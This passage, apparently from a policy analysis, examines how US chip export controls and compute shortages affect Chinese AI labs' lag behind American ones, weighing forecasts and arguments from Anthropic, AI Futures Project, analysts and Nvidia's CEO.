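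Releasing models less often would lengthen a company's average lag even if each model were as close to the frontier at launch as before. A company's best model falls further behind until its successor arrives, and on average it is half a release interval old. Lengthening the interval from six months to twelve would therefore add about three months to the average lag and six months to the lag just before each release.

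Moonshot's efforts to find chips show how much it depends on this access. Two weeks before the rule, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that the company was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe. Bloomberg also reported a contract for Moonshot to rent 32 Nvidia B300 servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At eight chips per server, the contract would cover 256 B300s, about 0.6 percent of the 43,000 needed to repeat Grok 4's training run in 90 days. That many chips could help with experiments or serving users but could not replace a large cluster abroad.

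If the rule slows Chinese releases, its effect will be hard to isolate, because American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. Z.ai's delay also began before the rule took effect. A lab can also respond to a compute shortage by using its compute differently. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It says GLM-5.4 matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, efficiency can make up for at least part of a shortage.

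### Whether controls can widen the lag

The main disagreement is about what happens as training runs grow. Harithas thinks China can assemble enough chips for now by combining smuggled, weakened and domestic ones, but won't be able to once a single run takes millions. The fivefold trend would soon bring a country using only Ascends to that point, since 2.5 × 10^27 operations already take more than a million 950DTs. Harithas also considers ways China could avoid this limit, such as training across several data centres or finding algorithms that need much less compute.

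AI Futures Project expected China to stay three to six months behind through 2028, which agrees with Raschka's calculation so far. But its scenario relied on a pooled national project and on stolen American models and methods, so a correct forecast of the lag is not evidence that the pooling happened. The group also expects compute to favour the United States if AI begins to improve itself rapidly in 2027 or 2028, but thinks China would be in a strong position if that happens in the 2030s, when China may make many more chips of its own.

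Anthropic believes the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing off smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation. A 17-month lag from compute alone would fall within that range, but it would occur only if Chinese labs stopped benefiting from shared methods. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and would gain from restrictions on them. It also has first-hand data on distillation of its models, which outsiders can't easily check.

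Chan expects controls to slow China without stopping it. The controls make large amounts of compute harder to get, but they also push Chinese labs to work with Huawei and Cambricon, which could strengthen China's chip industry in the longer term. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) also distinguish short-term shortages from a stronger incentive to develop domestic chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls and that there is little evidence of Chinese chips threatening the American lead.

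Chan also points out that Chinese labs are short of capital. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Lifting the controls would therefore not give Chinese companies as much compute as American ones have, though it would let them buy better chips with the money they have.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company profits from the sales, has argued that the United States needs to keep exporting chips to China to maintain its lead in AI. In the short term, exports would more likely weaken that lead. Huawei already can't meet demand, so Nvidia chips sold to China would mostly add to the country's compute instead of replacing Ascends. A hundred thousand H200s, for example, could do the work of about 200,000 Ascend 950DTs at FP8. Huang's case is stronger over a longer period, if the sales kept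 developers on Nvidia's software and left Huawei with less revenue to invest in better chips.
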